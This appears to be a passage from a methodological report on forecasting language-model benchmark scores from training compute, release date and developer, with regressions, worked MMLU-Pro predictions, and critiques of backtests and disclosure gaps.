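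Data-centre capacity gives only a loose upper limit on the compute used to train a model. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it reported that capacity as electrical power. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on an investor memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100 equivalents.

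Labs use most of that capacity for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments, rather than for training the model a forecaster cares about. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If Anthropic had used its whole estimated fleet for 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, it could have performed about 3.7 × 10^27 operations, 37 times the 10^26 that most of its 2026 models stayed below.

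### What developers disclose

Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no company had published the training compute of any leading model by December 2026. The chart Ritchie discusses, which uses Epoch AI's data, omits half of all models because researchers cannot estimate their compute. The gap is worst among the leading models of the past year, almost none of which has even a crude estimate. McCandlish's statement is the most informative recent exception, but it gives an upper limit for "most" models without naming them.

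Under the European code, the Commission's AI Office can get a model's training compute, parameter count and number of training tokens, each to at least two significant figures, along with the chip-days used. It has to request these details and keep them confidential. National authorities can get the compute only to the nearest power of ten. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, companies that build products on the model do not get the compute figure. They get a range for the total parameter count, such as 100 to 500 billion, which is too wide for a good compute estimate even before allowing for inactive parameters. Not every developer uses the form, because Meta did not sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*.

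Labs have begun to publish figures on how they use their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among uses. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that all frontier companies report this breakdown regularly and have auditors check it. Such reports would help outsiders guess how much of a lab's compute goes into training, but they would not give the compute used for a particular model.

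### Why the gaps are not random

Costa's audit, current to August 12, 2026, shows how these disclosure habits affect the data. It covers 62 systems chosen for their importance or usefulness to the analysis, so the percentages describe only this sample.

| | Systems | With compute estimate | With METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
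| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including all those released in 2026. Costa argues that whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer's practice, the type of access and the date, so an analyst cannot treat the gaps as random.

If a forecaster drops the models without compute figures, the rest are mostly open-weight models and older closed ones. A rule fitted to these must then predict new closed models, a kind missing from its data. If the leading closed developers now get more capability from each operation, through better data or more reinforcement learning, the rule's forecasts for their models will be too low. Overestimates of their compute, like Nesov's earlier one, would raise the forecasts again, and they might look accurate only because the two errors cancelled out. Filling the gaps with the average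 known compute would be worse, because the missing models include many of the largest.

A second kind of selection affects small models. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. If small models get into the database because they did surprisingly well, small models as a group will look better than they are, and the benefit of more compute will look smaller than it is.

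The date a figure became available also matters. Epoch AI could use Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3-70B only once Meta published them, and Nesov revised the Opus estimate only after Anthropic released the models. A backtest with such figures uses information that nobody outside the company had before release, so it will understate the forecaster's errors. To avoid this, a forecaster should save each estimate with its range, method and date, and keep the old value when a better one arrives.

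## Fitting a baseline to past models

A metadata baseline can be as simple as a single number. It makes sense to start there and add inputs one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the forecasts, because every input takes effort to collect and brings its own errors. The main example here is MMLU-Pro, because Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression to its scores using compute, date and developer together.

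### Rules without a compute figure

The simplest baseline predicts the same score for every model, usually the median of past scores. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried this on 92 open-weight base models (models that have only been pre-trained). They hid a third of the models at a time and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. The median was off by an average of 12 points on MMLU but less than 4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA error was small because the models' scores hardly differed. An average error of four points would therefore be very good on MMLU but no better than predicting the median on TruthfulQA, so a prediction method's error should be reported alongside the baseline's.

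Another simple rule is to repeat the score of the developer's last model, perhaps with a typical gain added. This captures the developer's strengths, but also carries over anything peculiar to that one model. Among the ten main developers in the data of Mertens and colleagues, the gap of 1.3 in log-odds between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 if the residuals are roughly normal. If a model's residual is independent of its successor's, copying the last score gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.7, even when compute and methods are unchanged. The rule does better when the two models share a base model or a training recipe, since their residuals will then be similar.

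A forecaster can also extend a trend over time, though how well this works depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports Kendall correlations between release date and score for frontier models given large computing budgets during the test. The correlation was 0.87 on FrontierMath, which means that, ignoring ties, the newer model scored higher in about 93% of pairs. It was 0.41 (about 71% of pairs) on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, and 0.07 (about 53%) on HealthBench, a medical test. Even a high correlation describes only the order of the scores, and a forecaster also needs to know how far apart they are.

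Release date also predicts capabilities much better among frontier models than among models in general. Developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones, so date is a weak predictor when a model's size is unknown. At the frontier, date is partly a proxy for compute. Across the periods Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute used for the top model rose about 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B in the earliest period to GPT-4.5 in the latest.

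### Compute alone

A compute-only baseline usually models the log-odds of the score as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier rule of this kind, by Owen, that uses the same line for every model family. This rule can make a forecast for an untested family, but it ignores all differences between families.

A baseline's accuracy depends on the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues compared two predictors using only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A log-linear formula missed MMLU scores by 8.4 points on average, while a more flexible method built from decision trees missed by 4.0. This is probably partly because small models score at chance level until they reach a certain size, and a straight line can't fit both the flat part and the rise. *Training on the Test Task Confounds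 Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) handles this with a curve that stays at chance level up to a threshold and then rises with log compute. With one extra term for models trained after November 2023, the curve accounted for 94% of the variance in the MMLU scores of 56 base models.

Compute predicts a model's general ability better than its particular strengths. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in models' scores on six benchmarks, but only the largest factor clearly rose with pre-training compute. They also found that post-training raises scores only a little on MMLU-Pro but much more on competition mathematics and instruction following. MMLU-Pro scores are therefore fairly easy to predict from pre-training compute, and the errors below are probably smaller than a forecaster should expect on a mathematics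 test.

### Adding date and developer

The regression by Mertens and colleagues has this form:

ln(p/(1−p)) = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here p is the MMLU-Pro score corrected for guessing. The period effect is 0 for models from October 2022 to September 2023, 0.702 for the following nine months and 0.692 for July 2024 to March 2025. The developer effect is relative to a reference group of small developers.

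The data cover 809 models, but they contain less independent information than data on 809 unrelated models would. Most of the models are on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models and used them for 770 models on the leaderboard, so models with the same base often have the same compute figure. Only 122 of the 809 come from the ten main developers. The sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the data do not include the compute used while answering.

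The regression has an R² of 0.526, which means that its squared error in log-odds is 52.6% lower than a constant prediction's. The typical error, measured by RMSE, is only 31% lower because it depends on the square root of the squared error. Even this figure somewhat overstates the regression's accuracy on later models, since it was calculated on the models used for the fit.

Mertens and colleagues calculated each input's share of the variation in scores by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging how much each one raised R². Compute accounts for 32%, developer for about 18% and date for about 3%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

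This R² is well below the 94% that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues obtained, but the two samples differ. Their sample had only base models with known token counts, and they ran all the tests themselves in the same way. Mertens and colleagues included fine-tuned models, used estimated compute figures, and took some scores from the developers. R² also depends on how widely the models in a sample vary, so it is a bad guide to the error on a particular new model. For that, the spread of the residuals is more useful.

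### A worked prediction

Suppose that Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, is about to release a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that the effect for the latest period still applies. Qwen's developer effect is 0.667, so the forecast is:

−21.10 + (0.789 × 24) + 0.69 + 0.67 = −21.10 + 18.94 + 0.69 + 0.67 = −0.80

Log-odds of −0.80 correspond to a score of about 31%, corrected for guessing. The chance score with ten answer options is 10%, so the formula in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives a raw score of 10% + 0.9 × 31%, or about 38%.

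Not all MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic points out that about 17% have between three and nine, so the true chance score is between 10.2% and 14%. This has little effect on a forecast as long as the forecaster converts normalized scores back to raw scores with the same 10% that Hugging Face used.

A range is more useful than the single figure. The 41-fold efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds. Extending half of that to either side of −0.80 gives a rough 80% range of 19% to 46%. This assumes that the spread is symmetrical and that Qwen's models vary as much as those of the ten main developers combined.

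Zhang and colleagues estimate that 98% of models with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute score below 56.3% on MMLU-Pro, which supports the upper end of the 80% range. If 56.3% is a raw score, it corresponds to 51% after the correction, a little above the top of the range, as expected for a 98th percentile. The check is only partly independent because both analyses rely heavily on the same leaderboard.

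The forecast should be about 24% instead of 31% if the true compute is a third of the estimate, and about 39% if it is three times the estimate. These shifts are smaller than the ordinary variation between models, so they widen the range only slightly. Suppose the compute estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction (Epoch AI's "confident" grade) and its error is independent of the residual. The 80% range then grows from 19–46% to 18–47%, so a more precise compute estimate would do little to improve a forecast like this one. With a factor of 10 (Epoch AI's "likely" grade), the range becomes 16–52%.

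The choice of period effect matters more. The regression has no data from a new model's period, so the forecaster has to supply the period effect. Reusing the last value, as above, assumes that methods have not improved since the winter of 2024–25. The forecaster can instead extend the average rate of progress between the first and last periods, about 0.69 in log-odds over 20 months. For a model released in December 2026, about two years after the middle of the last period, this adds roughly 0.87 and raises the forecast from 31% to 52%.

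The regression helps little in choosing between the two. The effects for the second and third periods are almost equal, at 0.702 and 0.692, so all the measured progress came between the first period and the second. One large step and one of about zero are not enough to establish a rate. Mertens and colleagues also tried quarterly effects and a smooth trend in months, and their estimates of the developer effects stayed much the same, but a smooth trend still has to be extended past the data.

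The slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.192 and a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 1.17 per tenfold increase in compute. It also seems to differ between small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' 122 models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. For Qwen in the latest period, the regression on the larger half predicts 36% at 10^24 FLOP and 59% at 10^26 FLOP, compared with 31% and 68% from the full sample. When forecasting a very large model, it helps to calculate both, although the fit for large models uses only 61 models.

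### What "80 to 90%" means

This study's best-known result seems to imply much greater accuracy. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, says that at the frontier "80 to 90 percent of performance is explained by scale alone." A reader could easily take this to mean that compute predicts all but 10 to 20% of the variation in frontier models' scores.

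Mertens and colleagues took the highest-scoring model of a period, divided its score in log-odds into parts for compute, shared progress, developer and residual, and calculated each part's share. Compute made up 77% of the score for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The parts always add up to the actual score, even when the other three predict it badly, because the residual is one of them.

For Llama 2 70B, trained with about 10^23.9 FLOP, the regression gives 15%, but the model scored 30.2%. For GPT-4.5, at an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, it gives 90%, and the model scored 84.6%. The regression missed by 15 points and 5 points even though both models were in the data used to fit it. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7, the developer effect added 0.3, and the residual, which a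 forecaster could not have known, subtracted 1.3.

The R² for the main developers' larger models is a better measure of predictive value. It is 0.614 with compute, period and developer all included, so about 39% of the variation among those models remains unexplained.

### Developer effects

The developer effects can change a forecast considerably. The table gives Mertens and colleagues' estimates of these effects, the multiple of compute that would have the same effect for a small developer, and the resulting forecast for a model from the latest period trained with 10^24 FLOP.

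| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute multiple | Forecast at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers (reference) | 0 | – | 1 | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 28% |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 31% |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 32% |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 34% |
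| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 36% |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 40% |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 48% |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 49% |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three developers that outsiders most want to forecast, have standard errors near 0.7. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 2.16. At 10^24 FLOP, that range would give forecasts from 12% to 67%.

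The main cause is that these companies have only large models in the data, with none in the smaller half of the main developers' models by compute. To compare them with small developers, the regression has to extend its compute slope over several powers of ten, so an error of 0.192 per tenfold step becomes 0.58 after three steps. If the true slope is steeper than estimated, more of the scores of OpenAI's models comes from compute and less from the company's methods.

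For the same reason, the 12–67% range is too pessimistic for the models OpenAI is likely to release. At compute levels close to those of its past models, matching errors in the slope and the developer effect largely cancel out, because the regression has to reproduce the average score of those models. A poorly estimated developer effect makes predictions least accurate when a company releases a model much smaller or larger than its past ones.

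The standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are also suspiciously small. Mertens and colleagues calculated standard errors by treating each developer's models as one cluster. When a developer also has its own effect in the regression, this method captures the uncertainty in the slope and the reference group but misses most of the uncertainty from having only a limited number of that developer's models. Nvidia's standard error of 0.07 is probably much too small.

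Errors in compute estimates can also bias a developer effect. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the resulting compute estimates are consistently three times too high for one company, its estimated effect will be 0.38 too low. A forecaster who then enters the correct compute for the company's next model will predict too low a score, whereas an estimate inflated by the same factor would cancel the error. It is therefore safer to take the new model's compute from the source used in the fit, or to correct the old figures and refit the regression.

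Using one effect per developer also assumes that a company's methods keep the same advantage for two and a half years. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to test whether the effects change. Maia Polo and colleagues instead give each model family its own starting level but assume that all families respond to size and data in the same way. They treat a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. A single tested model is enough to estimate a family's level, so a forecaster can use results from one model in a new family to predict the performance of larger models in that family. Their rule also treats parameters and tokens as separate inputs, because two models trained with the same total compute may differ in size and amount of training data.

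A family with no results needs a different treatment. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, assume that family levels come from a normal distribution around a common average. The estimate for an unknown family then starts at that average, with a wide range, and moves away from it as results arrive. The same idea would suit developers with only a few past models, since pulling those models' effects towards the average keeps a forecast from relying too heavily on two or three lucky results.

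### Architecture and training data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether details beyond size and token count improve forecasts. They recorded features of each model's architecture, such as the number of layers and how it encodes word positions, and of its training data, such as the share of code and web text. They added these features one at a time until the error stopped falling. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of their benchmarks.

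| Benchmark | Constant | Log-linear in size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens only | Trees, all useful features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, five examples) | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 13.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
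| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Across all the tests, the extra features lowered the error by 3 to 28%. The largest relative reduction was on Lambada, where the error fell by 2.7 points. On MMLU it fell by less than half a point, about a tenth of the reduction from replacing the log-linear formula with the flexible curve. A forecaster with limited time should therefore get the shape of the compute curve right before looking for architectural details.

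Most of the useful extra features describe data. Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better on HumanEval and worse on several language tests. Liu and colleagues checked this by training small, 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures, and the results largely agreed. Architectural choices unrelated to size had small effects. The effects that stood out were about 1.5 to 3.4 points of accuracy, after a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large.

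Even these gains are probably too optimistic for forecasting a model before it is tested. Liu and colleagues inferred what the training data contained by generating and classifying 5,000 to 10,000 text samples per model, so some of the features require access to the finished model. Their cross-validation also mixed old and new models, so a prediction for one model could draw on others released after it. Decision trees cannot extend a trend beyond the largest model in their training data. The study also left out mixture-of-experts models and models with post-training, which include most of the models people now want to forecast.

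### What the date term measures

Mertens and colleagues interpret the period effect as shared technical progress, but it may also reflect developers preparing their models for the kind of question in the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data, or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Unlike cheating, it doesn't require the model to see the test questions. At equal compute, base models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which shrank the gap on both tests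 to half a point.

A second experiment supports this explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which takes the continuation with the highest probability as the model's answer. When the same questions were presented with lettered options and the models had to answer with a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Since the questions were the same, leaked answers are an unlikely cause of the lead, and the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

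The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro, where the practice material reduced the gap only from 3.6 to 2.4 points and the remaining gap was statistically significant. This may be partly because most practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When MMLU-Pro was cut to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Test preparation therefore seems to explain some, and perhaps most, of the date effect on MMLU-Pro, but the experiments don't show how much.

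The timing is also consistent with preparation having caused much of the jump. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the whole gain comes between the period ending in September 2023 and the one beginning in October. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers' reports began to mention such preparation in late 2023, and moving the line by two months either way gave similar results. The flat period effect afterwards fits too, since preparation would add little further gain once most developers had adopted it. However, better methods that happened to spread at the same time would produce the same pattern in the regression.

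Developer effects have the same ambiguity. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, but neither was ahead once both had the same practice. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU, and that lead disappeared too. Liu and colleagues noticed that recent models trained on synthetic data, including Microsoft's Phi series, produce unusually many question words when they generate text freely, which suggests they were trained on questions and answers. This may partly explain Microsoft's high developer effect.

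Preparation can also differ between models with almost identical metadata. Zhang and colleagues mention that a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, which its maker named "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but no baseline that relies on compute and date could have distinguished the two models.

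The cause of the date effect hardly matters to a forecaster who only has to predict MMLU-Pro scores, as long as developers keep preparing their models in the same way. It matters when the forecaster applies the date effect to another test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the near-top score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics. A date effect fitted to one of these tests would have been badly wrong on the other. It would be even less reliable for a new test of dangerous capabilities, for which developers may not have prepared their models at all.

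## Testing the baseline on later models

Most of the accuracy figures in the previous section come from models used to fit the rule, or from tests that mixed older and newer models. A forecaster needs to know the rule's error on models released after the fit, and that error is usually larger.

A close fit to past results can't show whether a baseline will predict later models, because two different curves can pass close to the same points and separate soon afterwards. METR plotted the logarithm of 15 leading models' time horizons against their release dates, fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.98, and concluded that capabilities were growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that conclusion using the results for the same 15 models.

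The regression by Mertens and colleagues also fits past results better than it would have predicted them. In autumn 2023, a forecaster who assumed that methods would not improve would have missed the jump of 0.70 in log-odds that followed, predicting 33% for a model that went on to score 50%. By summer 2024, the same forecaster might have assumed that the improvement would continue at the same rate. Because the period effect then stayed flat, that forecast would have been too high by about 0.6 in log-odds, or 65% for a model that scored 50%. The regression avoids both errors because it has a separate effect for each period, estimated after the results were in.

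### Setting up a fair test

A fair backtest keeps the models in order of release. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, described earlier, does this with an expanding window, which adds each group of models to the fitting data only after the rule has predicted that group's results. A random split could fit the rule to a model released in December and then test it on one released the previous June.

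Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much the order of past results helps in predicting later ones. They tested the same 19 open models on questions from different years, so their result concerns new questions rather than new models. Predicting a model's accuracy on the next year's questions from its accuracy on the latest year's gave a mean absolute error about a third lower than using its average over all past years. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test that they scored month by month, the error was 45% lower.

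The inputs also have to be ones that were available at the time. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the term "as-of date" for the last moment from which a forecast may use information. The paper deals with forecasts by language models that may have read about the outcome in training, but a forecast made in a spreadsheet can also include later information. Examples are a compute estimate published after release, mentioned above, and scores on a benchmark that did not exist on the as-of date, since nobody could have fitted a curve to them then.

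Related models should stay on the same side of the split. In the leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B is the base of 167 models in the first period and 113 in the second, so a rule fitted to the first group can roughly predict the second group's scores. How much to hold out depends on the forecast. To test forecasts for a new developer, the tester should hold out all of one developer's models at a time. To test forecasts for OpenAI's next model, the tester can use the company's past models and needs to hold out only models that share a base with the target.

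Finally, researchers should compare every method with a few naive baselines on the same test models, such as the median of past scores, the developer's last score and the best score so far. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether an error of eight points means that the method is good or that the scores were easy to predict.

### Three measures of success

RMSE measures the size of a rule's errors but not their direction. A rule that always predicts ten points too low has the same RMSE as one that is off by ten points in random directions, although adding ten points to every prediction would correct the first and not help the second. The average signed error is therefore worth reporting as well.

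Interval coverage tests whether the stated uncertainty was well calibrated. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges for 20 models, about 16 scores should fall inside, though anything from 13 to 19 is unremarkable. Coverage is weak evidence when there are few models. With four, all the scores will fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges 41% of the time. A forecaster can also get good coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, so their width matters too.

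The third measure is the share of pairs of models that the forecast puts in the right order, which matters when a testing institute must choose which model to examine first. This share depends on the gap between the forecasts. If the errors are independent and roughly normal with an RMSE of 0.119, two models forecast ten points apart will be in the right order about 72% of the time, and two forecast thirty points apart about 96% of the time.

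None of the metadata backtests below reports pairwise ordering. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report it for their method of filling in a model's missing scores, which ordered 84% of untied pairs correctly, and 92% of those whose true scores were at least five points apart. Their method used other scores for the same models, so a metadata baseline would probably do worse.

### An early test: predicting larger models

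David Owen ran one of the first backtests of this kind and published the full paper in 2024. The summary in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes data on 11 architectures at 36 model sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted an S-shaped curve to the models with less compute and used it to predict the scores of those with more.

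Over a tenfold increase in compute, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points for aggregate scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The error grew over larger increases and was also larger for single tasks. The curve predicted more than half of the single tasks to within 10%, but missed some by much more. It was still clearly more accurate than a naive rule that predicted each task's average score. The method worked poorly when the curve was fitted only to weak models, because the flat start of an S-curve gives little indication of where the steep part begins.

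Owen ordered the models by scale rather than by date, so a model in the test could be older than one used in the fit. The data covered 36 model sizes but only 11 architectures, so many of the large test models probably had smaller versions in the fitted data. The 6-point error is therefore a better guide to the error expected when scaling up a known family than when forecasting an unfamiliar one.

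### Forecasting frontier models from compute or date

Pimpale and colleagues ordered their 38 models by date and divided them into four groups, which gave three test splits. The six benchmarks, all from the Open LLM Leaderboard, were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and tests of instruction following (IFEval), difficult reasoning (BBH) and reasoning about stories (MuSR).

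They compared two direct and four indirect methods of predicting benchmark scores. A direct method fits an S-curve of benchmark score against either compute or release date. An indirect method fits a straight line that predicts a measure of general ability from compute or release date, then an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score from that measure.

One measure of general ability was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

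For frontier models, the direct methods had an RMSE of 0.119 from compute and 0.125 from date. Predicting from date through the general factor had the lowest error of the six methods, 0.082, followed by date through Elo at 0.095. Compute through the general factor had an RMSE of 0.105, and compute through Elo had the highest, 0.197.

All six methods can make a forecast before anyone tests the new model, because they predict its general ability from compute or date instead of measuring it. A separate comparison in the same paper covers all models, not only frontier ones, and includes predictions from measured ability. The RMSE was 0.068 for predictions from the general factor, 0.080 from Elo, 0.102 from compute, and 0.146 from date. A forecaster who has only metadata can't use the general factor or Elo, because they require other benchmark scores or thousands of votes on the new model.

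#### Why date can beat compute

Among all models, compute was a much better predictor than date. At the frontier, date is partly a proxy for compute, and it also reflects improvements in methods. Using a curve based on compute alone means assuming that the same amount of compute yields the same capability every year, so its predictions will be too low when methods improve.

The compute figures also have problems. Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's compute into the minimum needed to reach the same training loss with the best balance of parameters and data. This conversion requires both the parameter count and the training token count. Their data also list DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model, with all 132 billion parameters instead of only the active ones, which would overstate its compute.

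The indirect methods use more data because they fit the second step, from general ability to benchmark score, on all the models instead of only those at the frontier. But an error in the first step carries into the second, which may be why the method that predicts scores from compute through Elo did so badly.

#### How few models the result rests on

Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no model with an earlier date, or with less compute, scored higher on the benchmark. In their published data, the test groups include only four models on the MMLU-Pro frontier by date: Qwen1.5 32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B. Three come from the same developer. On MuSR, no later model beats one that DeepSeek released in January 2024, so that benchmark contributes little or nothing to the date results.

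Ordering models by date gives about two dozen frontier test scores across the six benchmarks, several of them from the same models. Even 20 independent errors would determine an RMSE only to within about 16%, so the difference between 0.119 and 0.125 is meaningless, and the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is nearly meaningless. The compute and date figures may also describe different models, because ordering by raw compute puts three small Phi-3 models on the MMLU-Pro frontier and removes Llama 3 70B.

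The definition of the frontier also helps the methods somewhat, because the backtest counts only models that scored at least as high as all earlier ones, and a forecaster cannot know in advance whether a new model will do so. The best method's error is also probably somewhat too low, because the authors compared six methods on the same test models and the best of six results is usually due partly to luck.

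Pimpale and colleagues did not include a naive baseline, but their data are enough to add one. It predicts that a new frontier model will match the best score from the earlier groups. On MMLU-Pro, its predictions for the four models are off by 4, 7, 9 and 2 points, an RMSE of about 0.06. Across all the benchmarks, the RMSE is roughly 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how the errors are averaged. The baseline is about as accurate as the best of the six methods and more accurate than either of the direct methods.

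The naive rule does so well partly because no frontier model can score below the earlier best, and partly because the forecasts reach only a few months ahead. The oldest group ends around January 2024, the newest models date from September 2024, and some test windows are as short as two months. Over two years the naive rule would fall far behind the other methods, but we can't tell from this backtest how far.

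#### Using the result

Two features of the data make the task easier than a real forecast. The leaderboard tested the models in the same way, whereas scores that developers report also vary with elicitation. MMLU-Pro appeared only in June 2024, so a forecaster at the start of that year could not have fitted a curve to its scores. The all-model comparison is harder in one respect, because it includes a result that no method based on compute or date could have predicted. Qwen2.5 72B scored 1% on the MATH problems in these data, compared with 38% for the older Qwen2 72B, probably because the grading program could not read its answers.

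If the errors are roughly normal, an RMSE of 0.119 for a direct forecast from compute implies an 80% range of about 15 points on either side. Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, so a typical error on that benchmark would be as large as the effect of ten times the compute. The 15-point range is a reasonable starting point for an open model due within a few months, but it is probably too narrow for a closed model a year ahead, especially as nearly all the data predate reasoning models.

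The test is also hard to repeat on current models because of the missing compute figures that Costa documented. Pimpale and colleagues already had this problem in early 2025. For their own forecasts, they predicted Elo from release date and then capabilities from Elo, because most frontier models had an Elo rating.

### Predicting an upper limit instead of a score

Zhang and colleagues used far more data, from thousands of open models. They instead estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know how capable such a model could become after good post-training.

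The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted the limit on one period and checked it on the next, which gave three tests for each of six benchmarks. The main measure was calibration error, the difference between the share of later models that stayed below the limit and the intended 98%.

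An S-curve in compute had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points on the later models. The error was 2.4 points for a more flexible curve, 2.8 for separate constants in several ranges of compute, and 3.6 for a constant limit that ignored compute. These are errors in the share of models, so they cannot be compared with an RMSE in score points. They are large relative to the 2% of models that should exceed the limit. If coverage is 2.2 points too low, 4.2% of models exceed it, about twice as many as intended.

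A rule can be well calibrated overall and still be useless. A limit that is too high for small models and too low for large ones can still cover about 98% overall, so Zhang and colleagues checked coverage separately in each range of compute. They also calculated a loss that penalises limits far from the data, and on that measure the S-curve beat the constant by about 21%.

The limits were stable on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, with coverage within two points of the target from one period to the next. In the earliest test, too many later models exceeded the limit on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The MATH limit kept rising, mainly for models with a lot of compute.

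The stability on MMLU-Pro seems to conflict with the same authors' estimate above that the near-top score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52%. That estimate covers a longer period and holds the number of parameters fixed. Developers now train small models on far more data than before, so a model of the same size can use much more training compute.

The rolling tests have two weaknesses as evidence about new frontier models. Many fine-tuned models in consecutive periods share a base model, such as Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues also tested the limit only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they never tested it on a model trained with more compute than any before.

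A further test partly addressed the first weakness. It covered about 2,400 more open models from April 2024 to March 2026 and included a separate analysis of later models built on new base families. The old limits still held for nearly all tasks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, including several clear outliers from new families.

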